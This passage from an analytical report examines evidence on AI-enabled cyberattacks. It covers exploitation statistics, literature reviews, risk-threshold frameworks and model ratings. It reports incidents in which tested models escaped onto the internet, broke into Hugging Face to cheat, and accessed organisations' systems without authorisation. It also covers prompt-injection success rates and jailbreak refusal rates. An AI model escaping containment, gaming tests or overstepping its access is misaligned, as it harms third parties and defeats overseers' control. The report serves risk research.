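| Newly exploited flaws, VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 (mid-November) | 1.8 times |
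| Exploited flaws, Google | 127 | 141 (end of August) | 1.7 times |

The 2025 figure of 884 comes from VulnCheck (2026), and Greig (2026) reports both of Google's figures in *Google*. VulnCheck put the exploited share at about 1.8% in 2025, so 1.4% is a fall from the previous year and is stable only compared with the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traces a longer decline from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

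Exploitation may have accelerated sharply during 2026, even though the share of published flaws that attackers exploited held steady. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If the November figure follows the same counting rules, attackers began exploiting another 868 in the next four and a half months, or nearly 200 a month. The share hardly moved because the number of published flaws was rising just as fast. A change in VulnCheck's counting or a batch of late additions could also explain part of the jump.

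### Why the share does not measure AI's effect

AI can change both the number of flaws researchers find and the number attackers exploit. If it doubles both, the share of flaws exploited stays the same. The share would also stay the same if AI helped only the researchers, as long as attackers found the extra flaws as useful as the old ones and could exploit them with existing methods.

The number of published flaws also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organisations clearing backlogs and the growing amount of software. Epoch AI (2026) gives the example of Linux, which gained the right to issue its own identifiers in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. The published total also leaves out many flaws found by AI that are still awaiting repair and have no public identifier yet. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks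 exploitation, does not divide one count by the other, largely because the change in who may issue identifiers inflated only the published total.

Counts of exploited flaws depend on who compiles them. VulnCheck's count for 2025 is seven times Google's. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy copies of a medical records system in November and saw attackers exploit eight of the system's flaws. None was on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, so without the decoys they might have counted as unexploited.

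Exploitation also comes later than publication. Garrity found that the median delay for newly exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. It is therefore too early to know whether attackers will use most of the flaws published in the autumn. A surge of new flaws could explain the shorter delay even if attackers are not working faster, because it lowers the average age of the flaws available to exploit. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with Garrity's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

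Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that the average number of flaws exploited per month rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days accounted for 8 of these in 2025 and 11 in 2026, which leaves an increase from about 2.5 to 7 a month in flaws that attackers exploited after a fix was available.

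AI could plausibly have caused that increase, since a model can compare a program before and after a repair and work out what flaw the repair fixed. But a Google analyst told Greig only that it was "possible" attackers were finding this easier than discovering new flaws. The counts are small, and they show that exploitation increased but not how attackers did it.

VulnCheck has also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. This suggests that AI-found flaws are not unusually attractive to attackers, though with only 14 cases the true rate could be roughly half or nearly twice that. The rate doesn't show whether the attackers used AI, because the flaws are classified by how they were found.

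Even a perfect count of exploited software flaws would measure harm poorly. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers use it against one company or a million, and phishing and romance scams may not need a flaw. The forum study found the most use of AI in fraud, so these counts largely miss the crimes that AI seems to have changed most.

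## Literature reviews of offensive AI

Studies of laboratory tests, forum posts or exploit counts each cover a small part of offensive AI. A literature review collects many of these studies to establish how much evidence exists on a question, how good it is and what nobody has tested. A review cannot estimate harm if none of its studies counted victims, however many studies it includes.

A review can also turn up useful evidence that better-known studies lack. The two phishing experiments described earlier measured only clicks. *A systematic literature review of large language models in phishing attack generation* (Sivaneswaran, Hewage and colleagues, 2026) describes a university experiment that also measured how many recipients entered data on the linked page. When a model wrote the emails, 12.7% of recipients clicked the link and 5.1% entered data, compared with 10.1% and 3.6% when security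 professionals wrote them. Roughly 35% to 40% of the people who clicked therefore took the more damaging step of entering data.

### How reviewers choose and grade studies

In a systematic review, reviewers state a question, publish their search terms, set rules for which studies to include, and record how many papers each step removes. For *Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Intelligence*, Alqahtani and Kumar (2026) searched eight databases for work on language models in attack, defence and security testing. They found 1,002 records, 889 after removing duplicates, and kept 167.

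Two reviewers screened the papers independently. Alqahtani and Kumar report how well they agreed using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed, and *c* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The reviewers rejected about half of the papers at the first screening, so two people choosing at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. The reported κ of 0.81 means they agreed on about 90% of the papers. Agreement that high shows that they applied the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules were good.

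Alqahtani and Kumar's search terms, for instance, required every paper to contain at least one of five expressions, such as "jailbreak", "automated phishing" or "misuse". A paper about an agent that breaks into a test network could easily contain none of them. They also excluded preprints, which are papers posted online before outside experts have reviewed them. This removes some poor work, but also much of the newest evidence in this field.

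*Recognition Without Mitigation*, a review of autonomous hacking agents, shows how much a database search can miss. A Scopus search in June 2026 produced 35 suitable papers. The reviewers then looked through later papers that cited two early studies and found another 19, more than a third of the final 54. The review excluded benchmarks, capability evaluations and companies' threat reports, so it could not include AISI's simulated networks or Anthropic's accounts of misuse.

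After choosing the studies, reviewers can grade them. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) covers a defensive technique, but its grading method would work equally well for studies of attacks. Of the 289 publications it reviewed, 231 (80%) reported original experiments. The reviewers gave each experiment one point for each of eight features, including a comparison group, a suitable measure of uncertainty and a discussion of limitations. They rated 47% of the experiments high, 44% moderate and 9% low. The grades measure how complete a paper's reporting is, so a well-documented experiment on an unrealistic target could score eight out of eight.

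Reviewers also need to separate measurements from opinions. *SoK* (Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2024) analysed 95 research papers, 38 industry briefings, a survey of 549 people and the views of 12 experts, and reported the number from each type of source. If 400 survey respondents feared AI-written malware, their answers would be good evidence of public concern but would reveal very little about the malware itself.

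*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on AI hacking systems and included only papers with an experiment. The typical experiment ran each model only five times, and a model that fails all five attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 45%. Few of the papers compared the model with people, and none of the tests had active defenders. These papers are therefore much better evidence that models could do certain tasks than that they would help an attacker.

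### The July 2026 review

Siddik's review is less formal than these. It does not claim to cover the whole literature, and one person selected and graded all the sources. Its 99 sources are 68 preprints, 19 web pages or reports, and 12 peer-reviewed papers. A rule like Alqahtani and Kumar's would have removed the 88% that are not peer-reviewed.

Siddik decided what evidence each section needed to support a claim and then looked for sources that provided it. This is a reasonable way to write an overview, but it tends to miss studies that don't support the claim. The review is therefore a poor basis for judging how often studies reach a particular result.

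Siddik treats incidents more carefully, and discusses two sets of security failures that AI companies disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI reported that models taking a hacking test had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for information that would help them cheat. Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were offline, but their internet connection was live.

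Siddik marks every factual claim about these incidents with a "P", for preliminary, unless an independent party has confirmed it. The mark reflects the evidence for a claim, not its plausibility. Siddik also points out that OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts are not independent confirmation of each other, because both companies were involved in the same event and its investigation.

However, the "P" mark has only one level, so it doesn't show how much a claim depends on interpretation. Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 reconstructed events gets the same mark as OpenAI's explanation of why its models attacked, though the explanation depends much more on interpretation.

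#### The benchmark table

Siddik's main table compares 13 sets of hacking tests by type of task, number of tasks, best result and whether the work was peer-reviewed. It is useful for seeing how much the tests differ. Some require a working exploit, some contain hacking puzzles, and others check how a model responds to risky requests. Three of the 13 were peer-reviewed.

The table is much less useful for comparing results. Only one of the 13 entries in its "top result" column, the one for ExploitGym, contains a score. Others contain a conference name or "N/A", though Siddik quotes success rates for several of these tests elsewhere in the review.

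Siddik's review also wrongly cites a paper on mathematical reasoning as work on getting models to reveal their true abilities. It describes a GPT-4 result as "current capability", although the study first appeared in April 2024, according to Happe and Cito's list, over two years before the review. In that study, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when it had a description of each one, and 7% when it did not. Siddik concludes that models are powerful "when scaffolded", but the difference came from the description, which is information about the target and not part of the scaffold.

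#### Why Siddik does not combine the measures

Siddik sets out three signs of progress and declines to merge them:

- The best model completed 17% of ExploitGym's tasks.
- Success on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 10% to 50% in two years.
- METR found that the length of general software tasks that models can complete doubled about every seven months.

These three results are a score at one moment, a change in a different score, and a growth rate for work that mostly isn't hacking. Averaging them would produce a number with no clear meaning. Researchers could build a common scale by testing many models on all three sets of tasks and estimating the tasks' relative difficulty, but that scale would still measure only capability.

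Success rates that look comparable can measure different outcomes. Siddik collects success rates, ranging from 24% to 98%, for attacks that plant hidden instructions in the material an AI agent reads. The 98% comes from a study that measured the share of attempts in which the agent stored the instructions. In that study, the instructions led to a harmful action only 60% of the time.

The incident reports do not give a single probability of unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which models could have had internet access, and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. In the AISI challenge described earlier, agents took unauthorised action in about one run in 12. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, probably in large part because Anthropic counted runs from many different tests, while AISI counted runs of one challenge that happened to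 go badly.

Siddik therefore does not treat either company's disclosure as an estimate of how often such incidents occur. A rate from laboratory tests would also be a poor guide to crime, because it depends on how evaluators set up their tests, while criminals choose their own targets and want to break in.

### What has changed since 2024

In February 2024 the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*. The report divides an attack into five phases, from reconnaissance to evading defences, and examines which abilities of generative AI would help in each. It considers novices and experts separately because more novices would mean more crime against ordinary businesses, while more capable experts would mainly threaten national security.

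The report relied mostly on published work but also drew on a small experiment from June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never programmed, spent a week on hacking games with help from either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT helped them produce working commands faster, but they were bad at noticing when it was wrong. The experiment could reveal this problem, but with only four participants it was far too small to measure uplift.

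| Judgement in February 2024 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models do not seem to beat existing tools at finding vulnerabilities | Probably overtaken. Outside firms have confirmed 6,009 findings from Anthropic's models. |
| There is no evidence that models can complete several phases of an attack alone | Overtaken. Models have completed whole attacks on AISI's simulated networks. |
| Deception, such as phishing, is where both novices and experts benefit most | Still plausible for ordinary criminals. The forum study found most practical use in fraud and spam. |
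| Novices struggle to check a model's answers | Partly overtaken. Agents can run commands and correct many of their own errors. |
| Safeguards are hard to design because harmful and harmless requests look alike | Still true. Filters continue to refuse legitimate defenders. |

The first judgement has probably been overtaken, but this is not certain because the 6,009 findings did not come from a direct comparison with older tools. DFRLab presented both of the judgements that fared worst as descriptions of the evidence at the time, and warned that they might change. Quoting them today without the date would wrongly present them as current.

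An earlier review became outdated even faster. This survey of AI attack methods, last revised in January 2023, concluded that AI was not mature enough to carry out attacks without human supervision, according to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025). Happe and Cito write that the first paper on a language model carrying out one stage of an attack by itself appeared in July 2023.

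### Publication delay and mixed generations of models

Sivaneswaran and colleagues stopped collecting papers in spring 2025, and their review appeared in March 2026. Of the 36 studies they reviewed, 27 came out in 2024. Most of the studies on writing phishing messages tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Google's Bard. The review is therefore a good summary of what researchers knew about the models of 2023 and 2024, but it was published shortly before AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview.

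For seven of these studies, the review's table lists the model tested only as "ChatGPT", without a version. OpenAI has run many models under that name, so a reader cannot tell whether two conflicting results reflect different methods or different models. Reviewers could largely solve this by giving the exact model and test date beside each finding, where the original papers supply them. They could also repeat the search just before publication.

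Chlasta (2026), in *The dual-use dilemma of generative artificial intelligence in cybersecurity*, sorted 3,389 publications by topic and found that the yearly number rose from 7 in 2022 to 435 in 2023 and 1,848 in 2024. This growth is much better evidence that researchers became interested in the subject than it is for Chlasta's claim that generative AI is reshaping cybersecurity. The size of the increase is also doubtful, because the 62-fold rise from 2022 to 2023 may partly reflect how the two databases label or return papers.

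### How weak figures spread

When several papers cite the same small study, its result can look as though many researchers have confirmed it. For example, *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* and a paper by Sivaneswaran and colleagues both cite click rates from the same 2024 phishing experiment, which Heiding's team ran with 112 participants.

Papers also omit or change details when they repeat earlier findings. Sivaneswaran and colleagues give the click rates for GPT-4's emails and for the much more successful ones that people wrote with psychological techniques. *Cross-model evaluation* gives only GPT-4's rates and compares them with those of generic emails, which makes GPT-4 look more impressive. It also credits the team's later experiment with a 50-fold reduction in cost, but the original estimate, which had problems of its own, was that AI could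 make phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

#### The 80% ransomware claim

A more serious case began in April 2025 with *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from MIT's business school and the security company Safe Security (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024 that used ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to its summary, AI "drives 80%" of such attacks.

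The data do not support that statement. Siegel and colleagues listed eight criminal groups that they considered "AI-enabled" and linked 2,272 attacks, or 80.83% of the total, to them. The totals for the eight groups add up to 2,272, so the researchers counted every recorded attack by each group. If a group had used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, the figure would have included all of its attacks.

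The evidence that these groups used AI was also weak. For four of them, the paper's list cites advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, notes that none of the CISA advisories mention AI. Those four groups account for 1,707 of the attacks, and without them the share falls from 81% to 20%, even if every attack by the other four groups still counts. For Akira, one of those other four, the cited page warns of AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers.

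The claim nevertheless spread for months and lost its qualifications. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2025), the research group behind the paper, wrote in a newsletter that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. In September, Sivesind (2025) repeated the figure in *When Ransomware Meets AI* and said it came from comprehensive real-world data. The data covered real attacks but did not record whether each one involved AI.

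In late October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont publicly attacked the paper, and other specialists joined in. MIT had taken it offline by 31 October, according to Gooding. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* confirms the removal and adds that MIT gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

Two of the paper's four authors worked at Safe Security, which had a commercial interest in the subject. That was a good reason to check the claim, but it did not by itself make the claim wrong. MIT's name probably made readers less likely to check. They could have found the main problems without private data by adding up the table and opening its sources.

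The study's withdrawal leaves open whether AI had a role in ransomware. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that companies investigating real attacks mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is strong evidence against AI running most attacks from start to finish, but weaker evidence about smaller uses, because investigators who find a stolen password may be unable to tell whether a model helped steal it.

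## From test results to an estimate of real-world threat

A high score in a hacking test is a reason to expect more harm only if several other things are also true. The full argument has six steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The model succeeds in a test. Evaluators have to check that the successes are genuine and do not come from leaked answers or cheating.
2. It would also succeed outside the test. This takes results from many unfamiliar targets with realistic protections, ideally including authorised attacks on real systems.
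3. Attackers can get the model and would use it. The evidence includes its price, how well its safeguards hold, and records of what criminals do.
4. It works better than the tools they already have. Trials with a control group measure this most directly.
5. Defences do not absorb the gain. Testing this takes networks whose staff respond to alarms and have AI tools of their own.
6. More harm results. This takes figures on losses over time and a way to separate AI's effect from other causes.

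The evidence gets weaker towards the end of the list. The Zero Energy results are strong evidence of success in a test and some evidence of success outside it. RAND's trial measured improvement over existing tools, but only for the chatbots of 2025. Forum posts show how some criminals use AI. To assess defences and harm, analysts still rely mostly on judgement.

Suppose an analyst is 80% confident in each of the five steps after the test, assuming the earlier steps hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So even though the analyst is fairly sure of each step, they should think the conclusion is more likely false than true.

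Multiplying separate estimates of adoption and usefulness can count some of the same doubt twice, because attackers might adopt a model only if it worked better than their current tools. The argument can also hold for one kind of attacker and fail for another. A state agency might have the model but gain little from it, while a beginner might have much to gain but be unable to get past the safeguards. Harm could rise if the argument held for either of them.

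### Combining the steps in a Bayesian network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) proposes handling such dependencies with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities and the influences between them. Each quantity is a node with a few possible states, such as "strong" and "weak" for a spam filter. An arrow from the filter to "employee opens the email" means that the filter's strength affects the chance that the employee opens it.

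A node with no incoming arrows needs a probability for each of its states. Any other node needs a set of probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Software can then calculate the chance of any outcome and recalculate it when new evidence changes one of the inputs.

The paper's example starts from a broad threshold, which a model would cross if it changed attackers' methods faster than defenders could cope. Jackson and colleagues narrow this to attacks that manipulate people, and then to phishing. They sketch a network that ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its nodes include "AI Linguistic Mastery" for the attacker's side and "Technical Email Filtering" for the defender's.

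A version with only those two nodes and the outcome, using invented numbers, is enough to show the method. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a model writes convincing emails and, independently, an 80% chance that a company has a strong filter.

| Model's emails | Filter | Chance of this combination | Chance that the employee opens the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Strong | 56% | 4% |
| Convincing | Weak | 14% | 20% |
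| Unconvincing | Strong | 24% | 1% |
| Unconvincing | Weak | 6% | 8% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row and adding the results gives an estimated 5.8% chance that the employee opens the email. If a new test proved that the model writes convincing emails, the 70% would become 100% and the estimate would rise to 7.2%. If the company instead made sure its filter was strong, the estimate would fall to 3.1%. In this example, ensuring a strong filter changes the estimate more than confirming that the model writes convincing emails.

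The calculation also works backwards. If we learn that an employee has opened a malicious email, the chance that the filter was weak rises from 20% to 57%. Jackson and colleagues want analysts to use networks to update a risk estimate, find the variables that affect it most, and trace a bad outcome to its likely causes.

#### Where experts supply the numbers

A capability test could help set the 70% in this example, and a survey of companies could help set the 80%. The last column is much harder to fill, because doing so would require a field experiment that varied both the emails and the filter. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining whatever data exist with expert opinion, and using opinion alone where there are no data.

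One proposal is to weight each expert's estimate by the expert's confidence, expressed as a number of observations. Suppose an expert estimates a 20% chance that an employee will open a convincing email when the filter is weak, and is as confident as if they had observed 50 such emails. The estimate then counts as 10 opened emails out of 50. If a field test finds that employees open 10 of 200 such emails, the combined estimate is 20 out of 250, or 8%. If the expert had claimed the confidence of 500 observations, the same guess and the same test would have given 110 out of 700, or about 16%.

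An overconfident expert can therefore double the estimate without any new evidence. One remedy is to ask experts questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Cooke's method, one of several the paper lists for gathering expert opinion, does this.

Using published data takes as much judgement as consulting experts. Jackson and colleagues cite the 54% click rate from Heiding's experiment with volunteers as evidence about AI-written phishing. In the Braunschweig experiment, published seven months after their paper, the click rate among university staff was 10%. A network built on the first figure would predict five times as many clicks as one built on the second, so someone has to decide which group better resembles the targets of a real attack.

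The paper also reports that the Anti-Phishing Working Group observed 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. These counts help estimate how common phishing is, but the fourfold rise does not measure AI's contribution, because the period begins more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

#### How far to trust the result

Jackson and colleagues propose a way to reason about risk, and use their phishing network to illustrate it. They do not calculate a risk for any model. They acknowledge that nobody has a standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities, and that even with a precise estimate, society would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

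Analysts already use Bayesian networks for rare disasters such as ship collisions and chains of accidents in chemical plants. Those fields also have little data, but cyber attackers change their behaviour to defeat safety measures, which accidents do not involve. A cyber network would therefore need new arrows between its variables as well as new probabilities. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the network's structure. They also suggest checking whether a network would have predicted incidents that happened after it was built.

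The method's main advantage is that it forces people to state their assumptions. If two analysts disagree about a network, they can change one number at a time to find which one accounts for the difference, whereas they may not know why they disagree about a "high" rating. But readers may mistake a figure such as 5.8% for a measurement when most of its inputs are guesses.

### Finding the expensive stages

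Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose search for bottlenecks was mentioned earlier, address a narrower question. They compare their approach to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Evaluators could similarly track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve.

The researchers chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that use unknown flaws. They based the choice on more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents.

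The researchers then surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen major attacks since 2010, such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage would take if a typical Google security expert repeated the attack without AI. The researchers valued the work at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

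| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack tools | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Carrying out the final goal | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling the infected machines | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

The same test score can matter more at one stage than at another because the stages account for different shares of an attack's cost. If AI made preparing the tools free, an average attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If AI made installation free, the budget would pay for only 3% more attacks.

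The figures are rough. Leaving out one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, cuts the share for carrying out the final goal from 18% to 11%. The researchers also chose attacks that did, or could have done, exceptional damage, so the shares may not apply to ordinary crime. A gang that pays much lower wages would spend relatively less on skilled work and more on purchases, which would change the bottlenecks.

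Rodriguez and colleagues next tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on 50 private hacking challenges chosen to measure skills needed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at the time mainly offered speed and scale.

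A model's success rate does not show how much time or money it would save an attacker. A model that writes working malware 30% of the time could save days of work if failures are quick to spot, or nothing if checking the code takes as long as writing it. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring savings directly, by comparing the model's time and reliability with those of a person or an existing tool, but their published results consist of success rates and a chart of potential savings.

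Bottleneck analysis improves on a general hacking score by testing the abilities that would save attackers the most effort. It does not show whether attackers can get the model, whether they would use it, or how defenders would respond.

### How a capable model can pose only a moderate risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda focus on the steps that capability tests leave out. Besides the four factors described earlier that attract attackers to a technology, they list three that determine how much harm follows: how capable and malicious its users are, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

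Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study applies this list to the test described earlier, in which chatbots complied with nearly all of the neutrally worded requests. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate. They noted that the chatbots mostly sped up known techniques for people with some skill, and judged that the chatbots did not greatly cut costs or let attackers reach many more targets, and gave no advantage in evading defences. They gave this rating even though they expected state-backed groups to be among the users.

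These judgements have no numbers behind them, so another analyst could accept the same facts and reach a different rating, for instance by giving more weight to the state-backed groups. They also concern question-and-answer chatbots from 2024. Agents can attack many targets at once and need less skill from the user, as RAND's retest suggested. These differences would change at least two of the answers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected such changes and recommended repeating the assessment as models improved.

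Lukošiūtė and Swanda also describe a laboratory threat that attackers mostly ignored. A 2013 paper helped start a large field of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that an AI system misidentifies them. More than 7,700 of the papers that cite it deal with the subject. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical methods from this research to do harm. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

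This example shows that researchers can demonstrate an attack for a decade without anyone needing to use it, because an easier method works. But it is a single case, chosen because the threat did not materialize, so it cannot show how often laboratory threats fail to materialize.

### The thresholds developers set

AI developers have to make release decisions without a complete risk model, so most large ones have published thresholds, descriptions of abilities or outcomes that would require stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that thresholds set by the forum's members mostly cover either a model that greatly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks or an AI system that carries out a whole attack without human help.

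The wording differs considerably between companies. These are shortened versions of some thresholds in force in January 2026:

| Company | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help, beyond other public tools, to find and exploit valuable new flaws |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
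| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish automatically |
| Microsoft, "High" | Meaningfully help someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI, "High" | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |

The three companies' thresholds differ in what must be shown. Meta's concerns what the model can do, Amazon's also requires a comparison with existing tools, and Google DeepMind's requires an estimate of harm. A hacking test with no human participants could in principle show that a model had crossed Meta's threshold, but it could not determine whether the model had crossed the other two.

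Jackson and colleagues object that words such as "meaningful" and "material" have no agreed definition, and that many thresholds leave unclear who is using the model and what the basis for comparison is. They also criticise the thresholds' yes-or-no form because it treats a model just below the line as safe.

A few companies have set numerical thresholds. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework treated a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

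A numerical threshold is useful only if someone can measure the quantity it limits. In RAND's trial, novices with AI finished challenges 2.2 times as fast, which would seem to exceed a twofold limit, but the difference was not statistically significant. Applying such a limit would take much larger trials than anyone has published.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing decisions on many pieces of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough. More evidence helps most when the tests have different weaknesses. Five sets of hacking puzzles give a more reliable estimate of puzzle-solving ability than one set, but if none includes a defender, they don't show how well a model would do against one.

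The forum also notes that most frameworks contain little about highly skilled attackers, who could do the most damage. Focusing on beginners is reasonable if the concern is that there will be more attackers. But a developer that used only a threshold based on help to beginners could miss a model that helped them little but greatly sped up a state agency's work.

### Ratings by comparison with other models

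Developers of open-weight models often argue that, whatever the answers to the other questions, releasing a model should add little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable one.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* applies this reasoning to Meta's Code World Model (CWM). Meta compared CWM with the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

| Test | CWM | The other three models |
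|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hacking knowledge | 63.6% | 61.4% to 70.5% |
| Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles | 10 solved | 7 to 11 solved |
| Practice machines from Hack The Box | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Private exploit challenges | 1 of 12 | 1 or 2 of 12 |

CWM scored about the same as the other models or worse, and Meta concluded that the model was within its "moderate" risk level. Based on these results, a large increase in danger is unlikely. A small increase could go undetected, because on a set of 12 or 40 challenges a somewhat better model could easily get the same score by chance.

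The shortcut also assumes that the models would remain equal after attackers modified them. Meta did not test what happens if someone retrains CWM to remove its safety training or improve its hacking, because it assumed that attackers would not be experts in developing language models. That may be true of most criminals, but one expert could retrain the model and share the result with others.

#### Beam

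Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar argument for Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk "Limited", meaning that, compared with similar open-weight models, it does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the range of threats.

The rating is based partly on 50 private challenges from Irregular, with up to 1,000 commands for each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. On the 14 hard ones, it had the second-highest score among the models tested, though no model solved more than 6. It failed the single expert-level challenge. The two best models solved 31 of the 50.

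Reflection calls strong performance on such puzzles "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that a model would help real attackers. The puzzles are small and isolated, and they don't include hardened real-world targets or require keeping access to a network over time. Reflection also considered how an open model benefits defenders and how little Beam adds to the tools attackers already have.

Success on these tests is clearly not sufficient for a model to pose a real-world threat, for the reasons Reflection gives. It may not be necessary either, because a model that fails when working alone can still help a person.

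Most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, but Beam failed five of them while doing better than most on the hard ones. This suggests that something other than a lack of skill lost it some points, perhaps its scaffold, which Reflection had not tuned for security work. Reflection accepts that a better scaffold would probably raise the score, but argues that Beam would still be far from able to run a difficult attack alone.

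#### A baseline that keeps moving

Comparing each new model with the last can hide a large total change. Suppose every release adds 5% to the expected harm, and each developer considers that too little to matter. After 15 releases the expected harm has doubled, though no developer has reported a significant increase. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

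Developers can fairly argue that if an equally capable model is already available for download, withholding their own protects nobody. This is a good argument about one release, but it doesn't show that the overall level of risk is acceptable. Also comparing the model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools attackers had before AI, would show how much successive models have added to what attackers can do.

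### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

A model meets OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal. The threshold does not depend on what other models can do.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level for its upcoming model Astra because of strong results in early tests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that by the start of September OpenAI had rated the model "Critical", the first time it had given that rating. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating when it launched in November, Constantin reports, and AISI said in December that its Zero Energy results supported the rating for both models.

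The Zero Energy results fit the second part of the definition fairly well, since the models had only a goal and no planted route to follow. It is less clear whether the target was "hardened", because protections and defenders were missing. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. The disagreement is partly about what "hardened" means, as companies have not agreed on what counts as state-of-the-art security.

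The rating describes what the models can do without their safeguards. To estimate the threat level, an analyst would also need to know how many attackers can get past those safeguards. OpenAI tested the models on its own set of requests meant to trick them into helping with cyberattacks. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The share of attempts that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement. But attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from GPT-6 Astra. In practice, the chance would be lower because repeated attempts tend to resemble each other. They may also attract attention, which would lower it further because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

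According to Axios, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate users' work by mistaking it for misuse, even when that work has nothing to do with security. How much the safeguards hinder defenders is as hard to measure as how much they hinder attackers.

### Precaution or restraint

OpenAI took a possible "Critical" rating seriously before the rating was certain. People disagree about whether test results alone justify acting this early.

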